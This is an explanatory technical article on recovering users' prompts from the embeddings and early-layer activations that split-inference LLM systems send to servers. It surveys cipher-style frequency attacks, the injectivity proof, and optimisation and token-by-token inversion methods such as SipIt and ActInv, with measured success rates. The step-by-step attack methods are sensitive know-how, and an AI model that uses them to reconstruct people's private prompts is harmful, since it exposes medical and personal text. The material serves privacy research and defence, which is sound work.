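Many models, including GPT-2, also use the same matrix as both the embedding table and the output head. A server that runs the output head of such a model has the embedding table even if nobody gave it a separate copy. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) treat a public table as the standard case and call nearest-row matching "straightforward and robust".

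### When the table is secret

Suppose the user has a private table, perhaps one that shuffles which row belongs to which token, and the server's blocks have new weights to match. The server can no longer look the rows up, but it can still detect which rows are equal. In the toy example, it receives three vectors, and the first and third match, which reveals that the first and third words are the same but not what they are.

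This makes the secret table a substitution cipher, in which a fixed symbol replaces each letter or word. The classical way to break such a cipher is frequency analysis, which *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Models Crack Substitution Ciphers?* (2020) traces to the ninth-century scholar Al-Kindi. In a long English message, the most common symbol probably stands for "e", and the next most common for another frequent letter.

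Frequency analysis works much less well on tokens than on letters. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *AlienLM* that five letters make up more than 40% of English text, whereas a token vocabulary has a few very common entries and more than 100,000 with similar, low frequencies. Their system swaps every token for another under a secret one-to-one mapping and fine-tunes the model to work with the swapped tokens. Matching token frequencies against public text recovered less than 0.01% of the mapping. AlienLM sends the swapped tokens as text, but a server that receives embedding vectors can number each distinct vector and get the same kind of sequence.

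That percentage counts vocabulary entries, not words of running text. In a vocabulary of 128,000, 0.01% is about 13 tokens. If those 13 include "the", "of" and the comma, the server could recover a sizable part of a typical page, but that part would reveal the least about the user.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, tested a secret token mapping on Chinese medical questions. They gave attackers reference text for counting token frequencies, and made it increasingly similar to the questions. One attack matched tokens by frequency. The other used the method from the 2020 cipher paper, training a transformer to translate frequency ranks back into text. The table shows how often the first attack had the right token among its 10 or 100 best candidates, and the BLEU score of the second attack's output, which measures overlap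 with the original wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Text the attacker had | In top 10 | In top 100 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Chinese text | 0.14% | 1.01% | 0.01 |
| Other medical conversations | 0.43% | 3.83% | 0.55 |
| Another part of the same dataset | 3.19% | 16.51% | 2.10 |

Even the best-informed attacker could not produce readable text. This might change if the server collected more of a user's prompts under the same table, since word frequencies would become more reliable. There is also evidence that repetition alone reveals a lot when the alphabet is small. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained with a fresh random embedding table for every sequence, so it could learn only from the pattern of repeats. A small network attached to its final layer learned to decipher letter substitutions. But that model had only 128 characters to tell apart, and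 a prompt contains far more repeats of each character than of each word.

### Why a secret table is hard to keep

With a real secret embedding table, the server can learn more than which tokens repeat. The server's blocks were trained on the original table's rows and produce sensible output only for vectors arranged in much the same way. The obvious way to get a private table that works with these blocks is to fine-tune a public model on private data, but fine-tuning tends to leave each row close to its public value.

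Yukhimchuk and colleagues measured how close the embedding rows stay to their public values after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four public models on abstracts of medical papers, then tried to identify the tokens by comparing the new rows with the original public table.

| Model | Closest public row is right | Right token in the closest 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 34.3% | 39.3% |
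| GPT-2 Large | 29.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.3% | 16.8% |

These rates apply to a user who tried to change the embedding rows. Yukhimchuk and colleagues chose a high learning rate so that the fine-tuned weights would differ enough from the public ones to weaken the attacks. The attacker also examined each vector separately, and would probably do better by using a language model to choose among the ten candidates at each position.

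After lighter fine-tuning, the public weights are almost as useful to an attacker as the private ones. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 128 short passages and attacked the activations after its third and sixth blocks. An attacker with only the public version of the device's layers recovered 97.4% of tokens after block 3 and 94.2% after block 6. With the user's private copy, including the fine-tuned embeddings, these rates rose to 97.8% and 94.8%. The private copy made more difference to the recovery of whole passages. After block 3, it raised the share recovered without error from 43% to 51%. Both cuts are deeper than the embedding-only cut, and the extra depth should, if anything, make the attack harder.

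Rare words may be the worst protected. When a model has separate matrices for the embedding table and the output head, as Llama-3-8B does, training does not update the row of a token that never occurs in the private training text. At most, weight decay shrinks the row slightly without changing its direction. A patient's unusual surname could then match the public table exactly, even though the rows for the common words around it had changed.

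Designers can disguise the table more thoroughly, for instance by rotating every row with a secret matrix and adjusting the server's blocks to compensate. But rotation doesn't change the length of each row. Yukhimchuk and colleagues found that matching rows by length identified nearly every token when the model had not been fine-tuned, and none after fine-tuning. The server could also profile each disguised token from the attention scores it computes, and try to match these profiles to the public vocabulary. A little more fine-tuning changes the scores, so the server has to start again.

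A more basic weakness is that the response reveals entries of the secret embedding table. If the server runs the output head, it chooses each new token and sends it to the device, which looks up the token in the table and sends back its row. The server then knows both the token and its row, so every word of the response fills in another entry, and the response to a question about a diagnosis is likely to repeat the diagnosis. To keep the table secret, the device also has to run the output head and choose the tokens itself.

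Known pairs are valuable because they stay valid until the table changes. Kim and Kang gave an attacker 1,000 passages and their swapped versions. The passages contained about 20,000 distinct tokens, just under 16% of the vocabulary. The attacker could not infer anything about tokens missing from these passages, but the 20,000 would probably cover most of what a user types next, because common tokens turn up first.

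An embedding table shared by all of a provider's customers is not secret, because the server's operator can install the app and read it. Even if the app hid the table, the operator could type in known sentences and record the vectors that arrive. To keep the table secret, each user would need a separate one, and the server would need blocks that work with it.

### Sentence embeddings are a different problem

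"Embedding inversion" often refers instead to recovering a text from its sentence embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text and is used in search engines and document databases. This is much harder than nearest-row matching, because the model has combined all the words into one vector and the embedding table has no row for the result.

Early attacks recovered words but not their order. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to guess the text, then repeatedly embed its guess, compare the result with the target vector and correct the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, showed that an attacker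 could train on a substitute model without querying the original.

The embedding-only cut is far easier to attack than the setups that produced these results, though the results are sometimes cited as evidence against split inference. For a 32-token prompt to Llama-3-8B, the server receives 32 separate vectors, with 131,072 numbers in total, and can decode them without a trained model.

### What the embedding-only cut does achieve

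The messages contain no plain text, so an employee who skims or searches a log that stores only these messages will find nothing readable. This gives some protection against accidental exposure, which is the most that NVIDIA's description of prompt embeddings as "privacy-preserving" can mean when the embedding rows are sent unaltered. Anyone who has the embedding table can recover the text with a few lines of code. Sending embeddings also adds little protection in transit, because ordinary network encryption already hides the prompt from outsiders.

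The more useful gain is that the device can change the vectors before sending them. A server that accepts vectors will process them even if they match no row in its embedding table. If the device sent token numbers instead, it could only replace one token with another. Mai and colleagues add random noise to the vectors, and Yukhimchuk and colleagues apply a secret rotation.

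## Why the early transformer blocks do not erase the prompt

A device can also change the embedding rows by running them through one or more transformer blocks before sending them. After the first block, the row for the third token depends on all of the first three tokens, so it no longer equals any row of the embedding table. The early blocks do not erase the prompt, even though many of the operations inside them discard information.

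Attention replaces several vectors with a weighted average, and many different sets of vectors have the same average. GPT-2 also normalises each token's vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same result. The feed-forward layer uses functions such as GELU, which falls slightly and then rises, so two different inputs can have the same output.

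Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that for almost all weights, no two prompts produce the same activations. This property is called injectivity.

The injectivity theorem is about the activations inside the model, not the text it writes, so it still holds when different prompts get the same answer, as they often do. Thousands of users on X posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly disproved it, according to a blog post also titled *Language models are injective and hence invertible*. In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was "dog" every time, but the activations at the last token differed for every pair of prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest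 were 0.046 apart after the first block and 6.2 apart after the last.

### Why collisions are so unlikely

The operations inside a transformer block map some different vectors to the same output if any vector is allowed as input. But a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, which are represented as scattered points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two different prompts produce the same output only if the weights happen to map their points to exactly the same place.

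A toy model shows how rare such weights are. Its vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, embedded as the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Its only block has one weight, w, and adds w times the previous token's number to each token's own number. The last activation is 4 + w for the prompt "ac" and 2 + 2w for "bb", which are equal only if w is 2. The 12 prompts of one or two tokens form 66 pairs, and each pair collides for at most one value of w, so at most 66 values cause a collision. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them.

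The proof for real transformers follows the same plan. Write r(s; θ) for the last row of activations that a model with weights θ computes from prompt s. For two different prompts s and s′, define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The function h is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which is a curve with no area.

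A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If their last tokens differ, we can give those tokens different embedding rows and set all the weights in the blocks to zero, so that each block passes its input through unchanged. If the prompts differ only at an earlier position, we can choose weights that make an attention head copy information from there to the last position. The set of weights that makes a given pair of prompts collide therefore has zero volume. Since there are finitely many pairs, the set of weights that makes any pair collide also has zero volume.

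Training could still, in principle, push the weights towards a collision. One step of gradient descent changes them to

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the training loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that such a step can stretch and bend regions of weight space but cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. If the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, as they normally do, the probability of a collision is still zero after any fixed number of steps.

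The result also applies to a model cut short after any number of blocks, because the remaining blocks form a smaller transformer. It holds even for the last row alone, which is more than split inference needs, because the server receives a row for every position.

### Assumptions and exceptions

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 model families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, and all of them use such functions. A designer can force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding row.

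The written proof assumes that the model adds a position vector to each embedding row, as GPT-2 does. Llama models put position information inside attention instead. In these models, prompts that only repeat the same token a different number of times collide for every choice of weights, because attention averages identical vectors and the last row is the same however often the token appears. The start-of-text marker that Llama's tokenizer normally adds removes this problem. Even without the marker, a server that receives one row per token can count the tokens.

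The assumptions about training are further from practice. The proof covers plain gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the proof to smooth versions of other optimisers, including the widely used Adam. But the theorem doesn't cover low-precision training or clipping, which caps the size of weights or gradients, and developers of large models routinely use both.

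Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so the weights lie on a finite grid and "no volume" no longer applies literally. A row of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more prompts than that once they are longer than about 3,860 tokens, so some long prompts must share a last row.

*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that certain pairs of different prompts can have last rows that are arbitrarily close, and that low precision makes this worse. The model then can't respond to the two prompts differently, which leads to errors in counting and copying. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, which guarantees that the rows differ but not by how much. This problem matters less for split inference because the server also gets the earlier rows, and it only has to use each of them to distinguish the 128,256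 candidates for one token.

For real models, then, the evidence that collisions are rare comes mostly from experiments.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, other text collections and Python code, and compared the last rows for every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. The table shows the distance between the closest two prompts.

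| Model | After first block | Halfway | After last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The gaps are smallest after the first block, close to where a split system would usually cut. But activations also grow with depth, and when von Strauss divided the gaps by the average length of the rows in each layer, the results stayed roughly constant through the model. The small early gaps therefore do not mean that early activations contain less information.

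A random sample of prompts could miss the difficult cases, so Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts with the closest last rows, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared the results. Again they found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. This fits Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary gives only about 13 billion in total. This test is the most relevant to split inference because an attacker who has already recovered the start of a prompt needs to distinguish exactly these continuations.

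The effect of quantisation on collisions depends on what is rounded. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits, the smallest gap between last rows grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, which still computes its activations at the usual precision.

Rounding the activations is closer to what a split system does when it compresses its messages. Von Strauss tested this on prompts drawn from 100,000 film reviews and web texts. No prompts collided at 8 bits, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The test used plain rounding with one step size for a whole layer, much like the method that ruined the models' accuracy in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Rounding would probably make the model useless before it became coarse enough to merge a few prompts.

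### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues designed an algorithm called SipIt to find that prompt. It needs the activations for every position at one layer and the model's weights up to that layer. It relies on the fact that attention never uses later tokens.

The first row the attacker receives depends only on the first token. To find that token, the attacker runs candidates through the same blocks as the device until one produces a matching row. The second row depends only on the first two tokens, so the attacker keeps the first in place and searches for the second the same way, continuing to the end of the prompt.

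If the toy model has w = 1.9 and the user's prompt is "ab", the device sends 1 for the first position and 2 + 1.9 × 1 = 3.9 for the second.

| Candidate | Activation at position 1 | Activation at position 2, after "a" |
|---|---|---|
| a | **1** | 2.9 |
| b | 2 | **3.9** |
| c | 4 | 5.9 |

The attacker receives 1 and identifies "a". It then computes the activations for "aa", "ab" and "ac", and finds that "ab" gives the observed 3.9. Searching the embedding table for the value closest to 3.9 would have wrongly returned "c", whose value is 4. An attacker who can run the block can therefore recover a token that a table search would miss.

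For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V entries, SipIt tests at most T × V candidates. A 20-token prompt to GPT-2 requires at most about 1 million tests, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length.

SipIt usually needs far fewer tests because it chooses the order in which it tests candidates. It replaces the unknown token's embedding row with an adjustable vector, then adjusts that vector to bring the computed activation closer to the received one. After each adjustment, it tests the untried token whose embedding row is closest to the vector. The order affects only the speed, because SipIt still accepts a token only if its activation matches the received one.

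SipIt recovered every prompt exactly in the following tests, which Nikolaou and colleagues ran on a single A100 graphics card.

| Model and text | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, mostly sentences | 100 | 20 | 28 s |
| GPT-2, web text from its training data | 50 | 100 | 146 s |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 50 | 100 | 129 s |
| GPT-2, random tokens | 50 | 100 | 107 s |
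| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 549 s |

The method recovered random tokens as reliably as sentences, so it doesn't depend on guessing plausible text. On the 20-token prompts, trying candidates in random order also recovered every prompt, but took 65 minutes on average instead of 28 seconds. An adapted version of an older gradient-based method for finding prompts took even longer and recovered none.

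*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* independently tested the released SipIt code on 100 ten-token prompts, using activations from GPT-2's last layer. The code recovered all of them exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token. The paper's own method, which finishes adjusting the vector before choosing a token, was 27 to 47 times slower on those prompts.

With that slower method, the total mismatch between the computed and received activations stayed around 10^−11 for correctly recovered prompts. A wrong token made the method compute every later row from the wrong prefix, and the total ended up about ten orders of magnitude higher. An attacker can therefore tell whether a reconstruction is right without seeing the original.

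### What recovery costs

At 549 seconds for ten tokens, SipIt would need about 61 hours to recover a 4,000-token prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, even if each test took no longer on longer prompts. An operator could spend that long on one user of particular interest, but not on every user.

A cut near the start of the model greatly reduces the computation needed for the search, because each candidate passes through only the blocks on the device and the attacker can keep a key-value cache for the tokens already recovered. With two local blocks of Llama-3-8B, a candidate takes about 0.87 billion operations, so testing the whole vocabulary takes about 112 trillion. A graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second could do this in a little over one second per token, or about 75 minutes for 4,000 tokens, without computing gradients. These figures are estimates, and they assume that the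 attacker processes candidates in large batches. The random-order test on GPT-2 took about 8 milliseconds per candidate, which suggests that it processed them one by one.

### How much error the search tolerates

The received row may not match the correct candidate exactly if the device rounded it or used different hardware, so SipIt accepts any candidate within a small distance of the row. This works as long as the correct token is the only candidate that close.

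For a known prefix π, let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens v and v′:

Δ = min over v ≠ v′ of ‖F(v; π) − F(v′; π)‖

F(v; π) is the activation that token v produces after the prefix π, and Δ is the smallest gap between the activations of any two candidate tokens. SipIt still identifies the right token if the error in the received row is smaller than Δ/2. In the toy model, the candidates after "a" give 2.9, 3.9 and 5.9, so Δ is 1 and the attacker can tolerate any error below 0.5. If the activation for "b" arrives as 3.6 instead of 3.9, "b" is still the closest candidate.

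Having every row also helps the attacker here. The toy model's last activation is 5.9 for "ac" and 5.8 for "bb", so an attacker with only that number could confuse the two prompts after an error of 0.05. An attacker who also has the first row knows whether the prompt begins with "a" or "b", and so doesn't need to compare the two prompts' last activations.

von Strauss proved that half the smallest gap is the exact limit for worst-case errors, because a larger one can move two points to the same place halfway between them. Most errors are less harmful, since few directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions lead towards another candidate. An error above the limit therefore removes the guarantee without necessarily protecting the token, which matters for defences that add deliberate noise.

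Rounding each of a row's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves the row by at most √d × δ/2. Rounding therefore can't cause a collision if δ is below Δ/√d, which is Δ/64 for a row of 4,096 numbers. Coarser rounding may also avoid collisions, because this calculation assumes the largest possible error in every number.

Nikolaou and colleagues' runs with 4-bit weights are good evidence that quantised models are invertible, but weaker evidence about noisy activations. They present the runs as a test of robustness to noise, but if the attacker used the same rounded weights as the victim, the correct candidate matched exactly and there was no error to tolerate.

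### Injectivity alone does not make text readable

An attacker can reverse activations because it can compute them itself and check its guesses one token at a time. SipIt needs both abilities to work. Injectivity alone is not enough, since ciphers must also be injective for anyone to decrypt them.

If the server received only the last row, the attacker would have to test whole prompts instead of single tokens. The row would still identify the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the prompt to future work. Ordinary split inference can't use this protection, because the server needs all the rows to compute attention.

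An attacker without the weights of the device's blocks can't calculate what any candidate token would produce. The theorem still applies, but SipIt has nothing to compare with the received rows.

### Whether stored activations should count as personal data

In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original text into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their results that this reasoning does not extend to the activations computed from a user's prompt, which they call "the prompt in disguise". In their view, any company that stores, caches or transmits activations is handling the user's exact words and should have the same duties as if it held the text.

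*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reaches a similar technical conclusion, that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text. Neither paper is a legal analysis, and both tested attackers who had the model's weights and the activations for every token.

The argument is strong for a server that runs a public model, because the operator has the activations and can get the weights. Deleting the text while keeping the activations therefore does not delete the prompt. Key-value caches raise the same concern, and Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked cache as one way an attacker might obtain the data. A server like Cunningham's would hold a copy of the conversation for as long as it kept the session's cache. The argument is weaker for a company that stores only one row per document, or one that cannot obtain the weights of the device's blocks, because SipIt can't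 recover the text from what either company holds.

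## Recovering prompts by matching activations, and how depth changes the result

SipIt recovers a prompt one token at a time, and on an 8-billion-parameter model it took nearly a minute per token. Most of the other attacks in this family assume the same white-box attacker but search for all the tokens together. The server guesses embeddings for the whole prompt, runs them through the same blocks the device ran, and adjusts them until the output matches the activations the device sent.

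### The matching objective

Write F for the device's blocks, h for the grid of activations that the server received, and G for the guessed grid, which has one row per token. The attack looks for

G* = the G that minimises D( F(G), h )

where D measures how far apart two grids are, either by the squared differences between their numbers or by the angles between their rows. For each row of G*, the server then picks the token with the closest row in the embedding table, just as it would if the device ran only the embedding layer.

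The operations in the blocks are smooth, so the server can calculate how a small change to each number in G would change the distance. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. The server gets a better guess by adjusting every number slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and it repeats this thousands of times.

In the toy model, one step is enough. With w = 1.9 and embeddings of 1, 2 and 4 for a, b and c, the prompt "ab" again produces 1 and 3.9. Suppose the server starts from the guess (3, 3).

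| | Guess | Output of the block | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | (3, 8.7) | 27.0 |
| After one step | (0.78, 2.04) | (0.78, 3.51) | 0.2 |

The gradient at the start is (22.24, 9.6), and the step size is 0.1. The new guess is still slightly off, but its closest tokens are already a and b.

Real blocks are much less regular, so the search can settle on a grid that almost reproduces the activations but lies far from the rows of the true tokens. The injectivity theorem, which Fan and Wang cite as a reason to expect perfect recovery once the distance reaches zero, covers only prompts made of real tokens. The search moves through arbitrary vectors, so the theorem doesn't guarantee perfect recovery.

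### Why searching directly over tokens fails

Gradient descent can't search only among real tokens, because it needs quantities that can change gradually, and token numbers can't. There are also far too many possible prompts to try them all.

Song and Raghunathan proposed a compromise in 2020, in their work on embedding models. The attacker gives every vocabulary entry an adjustable score z_v at each position. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the guessed row is the weighted average of the whole embedding table:

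g = Σ_v softmax(z / T)_v × e_v

The temperature T controls how strongly the average favours the highest-scoring token. When the search ends, the attacker reads off that token.

This worked on older, smaller models but fails on current ones. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* reports that it recovered 0.4% of tokens after four blocks of Llama-7B and none after eight. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried it after only two blocks of Llama-2-7B, and the recovered text shared no tokens with the original.

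The two papers explain the failure differently. The first proves that the softmax shrinks the gradient. If the numbers in the embedding table are random with standard deviation σ, then with high probability

Σ_v |∂L/∂z_v| ≤ 4σ × ‖∂L/∂g‖

where L is the mismatch in the activations. For Llama-7B, σ is about 0.025 and the last factor is usually below 5. The slopes of all 32,000 scores then add up to at most 0.5, or less than 0.00002 each on average. The slopes of the guessed row itself are not unusually small.

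The mismatch stopped falling at around 0.01, whatever step size Dong and colleagues tried. They blame local minima, which are guesses that no small change can improve. Local minima are probably at least part of the cause, because their AdamW optimiser rescales each slope by its recent size, so small slopes alone shouldn't stop it. Either way, the remedy is to adjust the embedding rows themselves and choose the tokens afterwards.

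### Embedding Recovery and Token Basis Selection

Dong and colleagues call this basic method Embedding Recovery. It starts from a grid of zeros and runs for 50,000 steps by default. The guessed rows sometimes grew longer than real embedding rows, which led to wrong tokens. To prevent this, the attack can include a penalty that keeps the guesses statistically similar to the embedding table.

The tests used Llama-2-7B, which has 32 blocks, and 479 instructions of at most 63 tokens. The main score, F1, combines the share of recovered tokens that appear in the original with the share of original tokens that the attack found, regardless of order. After two blocks, Embedding Recovery scored 88.2 and returned 52.6% of the instructions without error. After eight blocks, it still scored 87.9 but returned only 6.1% without error, because the output contained stray tokens. For example, the date "2/2/2017"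 became "två017". After 16 blocks, it scored 7.6 on a random subset of 200 instructions.

The cause seems to be exploding gradients. To find the slopes for G, the server starts from the mismatch at the last local block and works backwards, and each block multiplies the result by its own matrix of slopes:

gradient at G = J₁ᵀ × J₂ᵀ × … × J_kᵀ × (gradient at the output)

If each block enlarged the gradient tenfold, eight blocks would enlarge it 100 million (10^8) times. Dong and colleagues measured gradients of around 10^12 after eight blocks of Llama-2, and gradients that large make the search unstable.

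Token Basis Selection is their method for deeper cuts. It builds each guessed row from a fixed set of perpendicular directions, computed from the embedding table, and adjusts how much of each direction to use:

g = (5/π) × arctan( z B )

The rows of B are the directions and z holds the amounts. The arctan function keeps every number in g between −2.5 and 2.5. It flattens towards those limits, which makes the gradient smaller.

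Dong and colleagues stress that this leaves about 4,000 numbers to adjust per token, compared with more than 120,000 when the attacker scores Llama-3's whole vocabulary. This reduction can't explain the advantage over Embedding Recovery, which also adjusts about 4,000. With plain gradient descent, switching to another set of perpendicular directions wouldn't change the path of the search, so the gain must come from the arctan function and from AdamW, which sets the step size separately for each direction.

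| Cut after | Attack | F1 | Recovered without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2 | Embedding Recovery | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| Block 8 | Embedding Recovery | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| Block 8 | Token Basis Selection | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| Block 16 | Token Basis Selection | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| Block 24 | Token Basis Selection | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| Block 32 (last) | Token Basis Selection | 56.0 | 4.0% |

Dong and colleagues then tested recovery from the middle of Llama-3-8B, after block 16, on the 25 longest prompts from each of two medical and two coding collections. With the best settings, Token Basis Selection scored 97.9 and 96.7 on the medical prompts and 92.1 and 94.5 on the coding prompts, but it recovered none of the 100 prompts without errors.

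The longest prompt, a patient's 4,112-token account of a herpes infection, scored 86.88. Dong and colleagues call this nearly perfect, which overstates the result, since about one token in eight was wrong or missing. But the recovered text is as bad for privacy as a perfect copy, because it still gives the diagnosis, when the patient received it, and most of what the patient wrote about a pregnant partner.

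Many of the mistakes were near misses. In one prompt, the attack returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend", whose embedding was the third closest to the guessed row. An attacker who tried the few closest tokens in the device's blocks would probably have corrected the error.

The scores depend heavily on the settings. On one coding collection, lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, from 0.0005 to 0.0001 raised F1 from 49.6 to 76.2. Keeping the rate at 0.0005 but using a different set of perpendicular directions raised it to 80.7. Dong and colleagues knew the original prompts when they compared settings. They note that a real attacker usually wouldn't, and suggest tuning on other prompts. A white-box attacker can also run each recovered text through the device's blocks and keep the one whose activations match best.

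The result also depends on the model. After 14 of the 28 blocks of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming, the attack recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding collection and 50% in the other without error. Dong and colleagues suspect that an extra bias term in Qwen's attention layers affects the result, but did not test this. On Llama-3.3-70B, F1 for mental-health prompts was 88.3, compared with 78.5 for the 8-billion-weight model at the same settings. The attack ran seven times slower on the larger model and needed ten times the memory, but the paper gives no running times in minutes or seconds. The 70B result seems to rest on few prompts, and the search did not converge for at least one of them.

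### A two-stage attack with language-model guesses

The attack in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* improves both the search and the choice of tokens. Its main target is Llama-65B, which has 80 blocks, and its main data are 150 airline reviews. The attacker is one of three to five participants in a Petals-like network and receives activations from the blocks before its own.

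In this setting, plain matching produced rows far from the true embeddings. The first stage therefore adds a second term to the objective:

minimise ‖F(G) − h‖² + λ × Σ_j min_v ‖g_j − e_v‖²

The new term is the squared distance from each guessed row g_j to the nearest row of the embedding table. It pulls the search towards grids that could come from real tokens. The attack also keeps each number within the range of values in the same column of the table. By default it takes 2,000 steps with λ set to 0.1.

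In the second stage, the server chooses the tokens from left to right. At each position, it collects the ten tokens whose embeddings are closest to the guessed row and the ten that a smaller language model, Llama-7B, ranks as most likely to come next given the text recovered so far. It appends each candidate to the recovered text, runs the result through the earlier blocks, and keeps the candidate whose activation is closest to the observed one.

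The language model helps most with punctuation and words like "of", which are easy to predict from context but have embeddings that are easy to confuse. Testing the whole vocabulary would recover every token, as SipIt does, but would need at least 1,600 times as many tests.

The next table shows what each stage contributed after 60 blocks. The last column counts names and other key terms that came back complete.

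| First stage | Second stage | Tokens recovered | Key terms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | Nearest token | 38.5% | 4.0% |
| Extra term added | Nearest token | 54.9% | 19.0% |
| Plain matching | Candidates tested | 65.1% | 26.7% |
| Extra term added | Candidates tested | 88.4% | 66.1% |

These percentages count a token as correct only if it is in the right position, so they are stricter than F1. Accuracy was 93.2% after 16 blocks, 91.0% after 32, 89.9% after 48 and 87.5% after 64. Accuracy on key terms fell faster, from 77.3% to 65.5%, because a name often takes several tokens and one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. The attack also recovered more than 90% of tokens from medical and legal texts.

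In one sample, the attack garbled the opening of a review, turning the flight number JP650 into "pp250", but reproduced the rest word for word. A wrong token therefore doesn't always cause errors in later ones. The first stage had already placed the later rows near the right tokens, so the second stage could still choose correctly despite the earlier errors.

### ActInv, the simplest version

Fan and Wang argue that recovering prompts is easier than the two-stage attack and Token Basis Selection suggest. Their attack, ActInv, uses neither a penalty nor a language model. It starts from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, adjusts them over 2,000 steps while comparing activations by angle, and then picks the nearest token at each position.

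They tested the attack after five local blocks on ten models from two families, Qwen3 and Falcon3. The prompts were general questions from AlpacaEval, averaging 36 tokens, and patients' questions from iCliniq, averaging 112. Precision is the share of recovered tokens that are correct, and recall is the share of original tokens that the attack recovered.

| Model | General questions, precision / recall | Medical questions, precision / recall |
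|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.83 / 98.54 | 99.81 / 98.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.91 / 99.31 | 99.82 / 99.28 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.95 / 99.49 | 99.90 / 99.47 |
| Falcon3-1B | 95.69 / 92.25 | 96.81 / 92.10 |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.25 / 99.14 | 99.20 / 99.12 |

Precision and recall both exceeded 98% for all six Qwen3 models and the largest Falcon3 model, which account for 14 of the 20 tests. ActInv returns as many tokens as the prompt had, so precision and recall would be equal if Fan and Wang had compared tokens position by position. They probably counted matching tokens regardless of position. A separate score that depends on word order was usually above 0.96 out of 1.

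Fan and Wang then ran five attacks on general questions to Qwen3-8B, again after five blocks and on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. The score is the average of precision and recall.

| Attack | Prompts | Score | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor (Luo and colleagues) | Full length | 43.08 | 0.22 min |
| Token Basis Selection | Full length | 88.32 | 7.43 min |
| Two-stage attack | Full length | 98.48 | 9.59 min |
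| ActInv | Full length | 99.52 | 7.20 min |
| SipIt | Cut to a tenth | 99.69 | 4.92 min |
| ActInv | Cut to a tenth | 99.65 | 0.78 min |

Fan and Wang shortened the prompts for SipIt because it was so slow. A tenth of a 36-token question is about four tokens, so the last two rows are weak evidence about prompts of ordinary length. The time for the trained predictor does not include the time spent training it.

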